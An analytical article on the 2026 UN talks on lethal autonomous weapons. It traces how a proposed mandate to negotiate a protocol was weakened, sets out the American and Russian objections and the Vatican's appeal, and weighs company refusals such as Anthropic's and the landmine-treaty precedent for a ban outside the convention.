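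The final description excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out chooses the specific target and timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents. It would therefore exclude a drone that homes in on a tank its pilot marked, but cover a weapon that searches for its own target. Leo's demand requires almost the same distinction. The United States, Russia and China accepted the description, but none agreed to ban the weapons it covers.

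The experts also agreed that armies should use such weapons under responsible human command, limit where and how long they operate, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They asked for precautions against automation bias and said that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

States removed other safeguards from the report in the last days of the talks. Diplomats discussed the changes at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the automatic transcript provided by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Ireland regretted the loss of text on the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable, and for lawyers to review them again after modification. Brazil said the report also left out the existing legal ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for the last-minute changes.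 States had therefore dropped traceability, Leo's first requirement in paragraph 200, eight weeks before he spoke.

The ICRC's representative called the report "a missed opportunity" but a sufficient basis for negotiations. The representative then said in a dozen ways that the group's mandate was finished, and concluded that the only sensible next step was to write the treaty.

### The proposals on the table

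Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference's committee on these weapons, published a draft mandate on 23 October. It gave the experts 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and 15 in 2028 to produce a draft protocol (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft within a year, after 25 days of talks.

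On 29 October, the day before Leo's speech, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for the convention's members to start negotiating an "instrument", which could be a treaty or a non-binding text. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was one of nine states that abstained.

The United States made its own proposal on 4 November for a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031.

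During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted the governments that favoured binding rules. Its headline was *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. Being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than support, and the campaign has an interest in a high number. Still, the convention has only 128 members, and the ICRC also found that an overwhelming majority of the states at the conference favoured negotiations.

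### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

At the start of the conference, on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda. The members never adopted an agenda or their rules of procedure, and they did much of the remaining work in private.

In September, at the opening session of the preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate had already complained that non-governmental observers made "accusatory, politicized statements" against member states, according to the UN transcript. He accepted the rules of procedure for that meeting only, on condition that observers kept to their areas of expertise and accused nobody.

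Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the fullest account of how the members then weakened Schialer's proposal. The main versions were these:

| When | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or perhaps an "instrument or instruments" |
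| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. Supporters of a treaty first gave up on making the text binding, and the word "negotiate" was their last concession. By two in the morning they had stopped asking for a promise of a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 both were gone from the text. Delegates told Løvold that Russia's head of delegation said Moscow had not instructed him to accept negotiations of any kind.

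Løvold clearly wants a treaty, and he relied partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings, so his version of who objected to which word may be incomplete. In his headline he blames both Russia and the United States, although in his account of the final hours only Russia refuses specific words. But the United States had argued openly for a non-binding text, and the result suited it.

### What the experts must now do

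The final document gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument that explains how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how armies should put it into practice. The group must also consider whether that law needs developing. Its 2028 report to the members must recommend a legal form for the text, including whether they should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and must decide everything by consensus.

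The experts' 2023 mandate was only for the elements of an instrument, but the new one is for the instrument itself. The deadline is the one Schialer proposed, and the number of days is the one the United States proposed.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Swiss also argued that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. That is a reasonable defence of what Thöni could achieve that night, because the old mandate had run out and the talks might have ended altogether without a compromise.

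The ICRC regretted that states had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who had briefed Vatican officials three weeks earlier, called the result "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the result raised doubts about whether the convention was still a viable place to negotiate.

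The critics are right about the likely delay, but the lost word may matter less than it seems. Experts with a mandate to negotiate would also have needed consensus, so Russia or the United States could still have blocked a protocol in 2028. And in 2002 the members asked an earlier group to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded bombs and shells without saying that it would be binding, then adopted a binding protocol the following year. But that protocol dealt mainly with clearing up after a war, and the main military powers, which came to accept it, have given little sign that they would accept one on weapons they want to use.

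### The American and Russian reasons

The United States objects to a binding agreement, but not to an agreement as such. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it wrote that the experts' mandate pointed towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument". In its November paper, it argued that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it at once, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

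Amending a treaty does take years, while targeting software can change in a week. But a rule such as "do not let a weapon select people as targets" does not depend on the software, so it would not need frequent revision. A government can also abandon a non-binding text as quickly as it adopts one.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported another American worry, that a treaty would hold back useful weapons in the countries that obeyed it. This is the most serious objection, because inspectors would find it very hard to tell whether a rival was cheating. But the non-binding text that the United States proposed has the same problem, since it would restrain only the states that chose to follow it.

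Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or bans, because humanitarian law already applies in full. He also said autonomous weapons have big advantages. But he called human control "an important element" in obeying the law, and said each state should decide what form that control takes.

Like Leo, Russia and almost every other government at the Geneva talks accept human control in principle, so the phrase alone no longer separates supporters of a ban from opponents. They disagree about whether anyone outside an army may say how much control is enough. Leo's adjectives "effective" and "informed" are therefore more useful in Geneva than the word "control", because an outsider could test them, for example by asking how long an officer has to examine each target.

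### Did the pope's appeal change anything?

The Holy See took part in the conference as a member and submitted what Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* calls a position paper. Infovaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the Holy See asked for a moratorium, a binding treaty and a ban on autonomous weapons that choose people as targets. Payne's *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial* (2026) reports that the Vatican argued that life-and-death decisions in war must stay under human control and that nobody should delegate them to AI.

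The Vatican's diplomats asked for a moratorium, which Leo had not mentioned. But they may have asked for less than he did by seeking a ban on weapons that choose people as targets. That ban is close to the ICRC's proposal and could leave the tank-hunting weapon legal, while Leo spoke of lethal autonomous weapons in general.

There is no evidence that Leo's appeal changed any government's position. The states that wanted a treaty had said so before he spoke. In September Brazil called for negotiations on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria did so for the African members. Schialer published his draft a week before the speech, and the UN vote took place the day before it. The United States proposed its non-binding text five days after the speech, and Russia did not change its position. The text the conference adopted was weaker than the one under discussion when Leo spoke.

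Of the seven governments that asked for a treaty within a year, all but New Zealand's represent countries with a strong Catholic tradition. The Church's long campaign may have helped form their views. But Austria and Brazil had already proposed negotiations in 2018, when Leo was a bishop in Peru, and both have a record of supporting disarmament treaties for their own reasons. A pope's influence on public opinion would also take longer than three weeks to affect negotiations.

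Leo had asked for "concrete steps" towards a ban. The mandate to draft a text is a concrete step towards some kind of agreement, but it can hardly be called a step towards a ban, because the members removed the reference to prohibitions.

### The law that applies without a treaty

Until states agree on new rules, humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. An officer breaks the law if she releases a weapon that searches for its own targets in a town where it cannot tell fighters from civilians. If only enemy soldiers are present, she is probably acting legally, even though the weapon chooses which of them to kill. Existing law mostly concerns who is killed and whether the attacker took enough care, so it does not contain Leo's principle.

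Many states must also review a new weapon before they use it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) points out that Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions legally requires these reviews of the states that have joined it. A state that develops or buys a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons adds further checks.

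States carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish the results, so the reviews lack the independence Leo asked for. A reviewer also approves a particular version of a weapon, but an army may update the weapon's software many times afterwards. In September the United States said the questions the experts had not had time to settle included when a modified weapon needs a new review.

Some lawyers look for a broader rule in the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899. Under the clause, people not covered by a treaty remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Papal appeals and opinion polls are some evidence of public conscience. Løvold cites a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. But the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty,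 was involved in the survey, and people can support controls without wanting a ban. Most governments have not treated the Martens clause as a prohibition in its own right, and a court would be unlikely to convict an officer based on it.

### Limits set by AI companies

Companies can refuse to supply what the law permits. Crux reported that by February 2026, industry leaders reluctant to help the Pentagon with autonomous weapons and espionage were facing threats. The best-known case is Anthropic, which lost its federal contracts because it would not drop its safeguards on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

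Anthropic's reasons differ from Leo's. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in February that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but said such weapons might one day be critical for national defence. His objection would disappear if the models improved enough, but Leo's would remain. A treaty based on Amodei's argument would require weapons to pass a test, while one based on Leo's would forbid some weapons however well they performed.

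Even a firm refusal by one company has limited effect. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown with Anthropic. A company can also reverse its position, as Google did in 2025 when it dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons. A drone can recognise tanks without a large language model. An army can train a small image-recognition program for that itself, and no supplier's terms would apply to it.

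Company limits still have some value. Anthropic's refusal drew public attention to the argument about autonomous weapons and showed that a supplier could turn down a powerful customer, though the company suffered serious consequences. But a few unelected executives should not decide which weapons are acceptable. In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, Leo makes a related complaint about private control of AI, and it applies even when the executives make the choice he would have made.

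### A treaty outside the convention

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will now have to do so elsewhere. States took this route with landmines. In May 1996 the convention's members agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. That October Canada invited any willing government to come back and sign a ban by the end of 1997, and 122 did so in Ottawa that December. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

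The landmine ban nonetheless influenced some countries outside it. The United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines for decades, and most of the countries that once made them stopped production. Countries were still joining the treaty in 2025, when Archbishop Ettore Balestrero congratulated the Marshall Islands on ratifying it (*Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero*, 2025).

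That same year, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving. The ban had held well while its members felt safe, but these five were among the members with the most reason to expect an invasion. Each borders Russia, which has used mines heavily in Ukraine, and their governments decided that they could no longer do without a weapon their likely enemy had kept. The United States had also sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

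A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to uphold than the 1997 ban on landmines. By then many generals thought mines were of little use, but many now expect autonomous weapons to be decisive. Violations would also be harder to prove, which would make it harder to shame an army that broke the ban. Anyone can photograph a mine, but the wreck of a drone seldom shows whether a person chose its target.

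Singapore argued against an outside treaty at the preparatory meeting, saying binding rules would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most able to build these weapons did not join. The Japanese report applies this argument to Japan. Russia and North Korea voted against the UN resolution in October and China abstained, so Japan could be bound by a treaty that none of these neighbours had signed. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere, and India and South Korea also fear competing sets of rules. The 98 governments that Stop Killer Robots counted would therefore not all follow a country that led separate treaty talks, as Canada did on landmines.

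But a protocol to the convention would not automatically bind the main powers either. Members have to join each protocol separately, and by May 2026 only 111 of the 128 had joined the one on blinding lasers. The United States did not join that protocol until 2009. Negotiating within the convention gives the main powers a say in the text, which makes them more likely to accept it, but they could still decline to ratify it.

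Governments also have options besides working by consensus or writing a separate treaty. At the preparatory meeting, Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the members call a conference on a new protocol. That would start negotiations over Russia's objection. But the article requires states to adopt a protocol the same way they adopted the convention, which was by consensus in 1980, so one country might still be able to block the result.

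The UN General Assembly decides by majority. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. The vote of 163 to 5 in October shows that a majority supports some agreement, but many of those governments voted for talks inside the convention and might not support a treaty written without the United States.

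An outside treaty would do little at first for people living near the front in Ukraine, since Russia would not sign it and Ukraine probably would not either. It could do more elsewhere, because most armies buy their weapons and it would stop member states from buying or selling drones that select people as targets. United States allies that joined would also have to decide what their soldiers may do in joint operations. Countries that could not realistically build such weapons may find a ban on the trade worthwhile even without the main powers, particularly if it keeps the weapons from neighbours and armed groups.

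Supporters of a treaty can take part in the drafting until 2028 while preparing their own text, which would include the ICRC's two prohibitions. If the experts then recommend another non-binding document, governments such as South Africa's, which want negotiations but only inside the convention, would find that position harder to defend. However, waiting could make a ban harder to achieve. States banned blinding lasers before any army relied on them, but by 2028 many armies may already depend on weapons that select their own targets.
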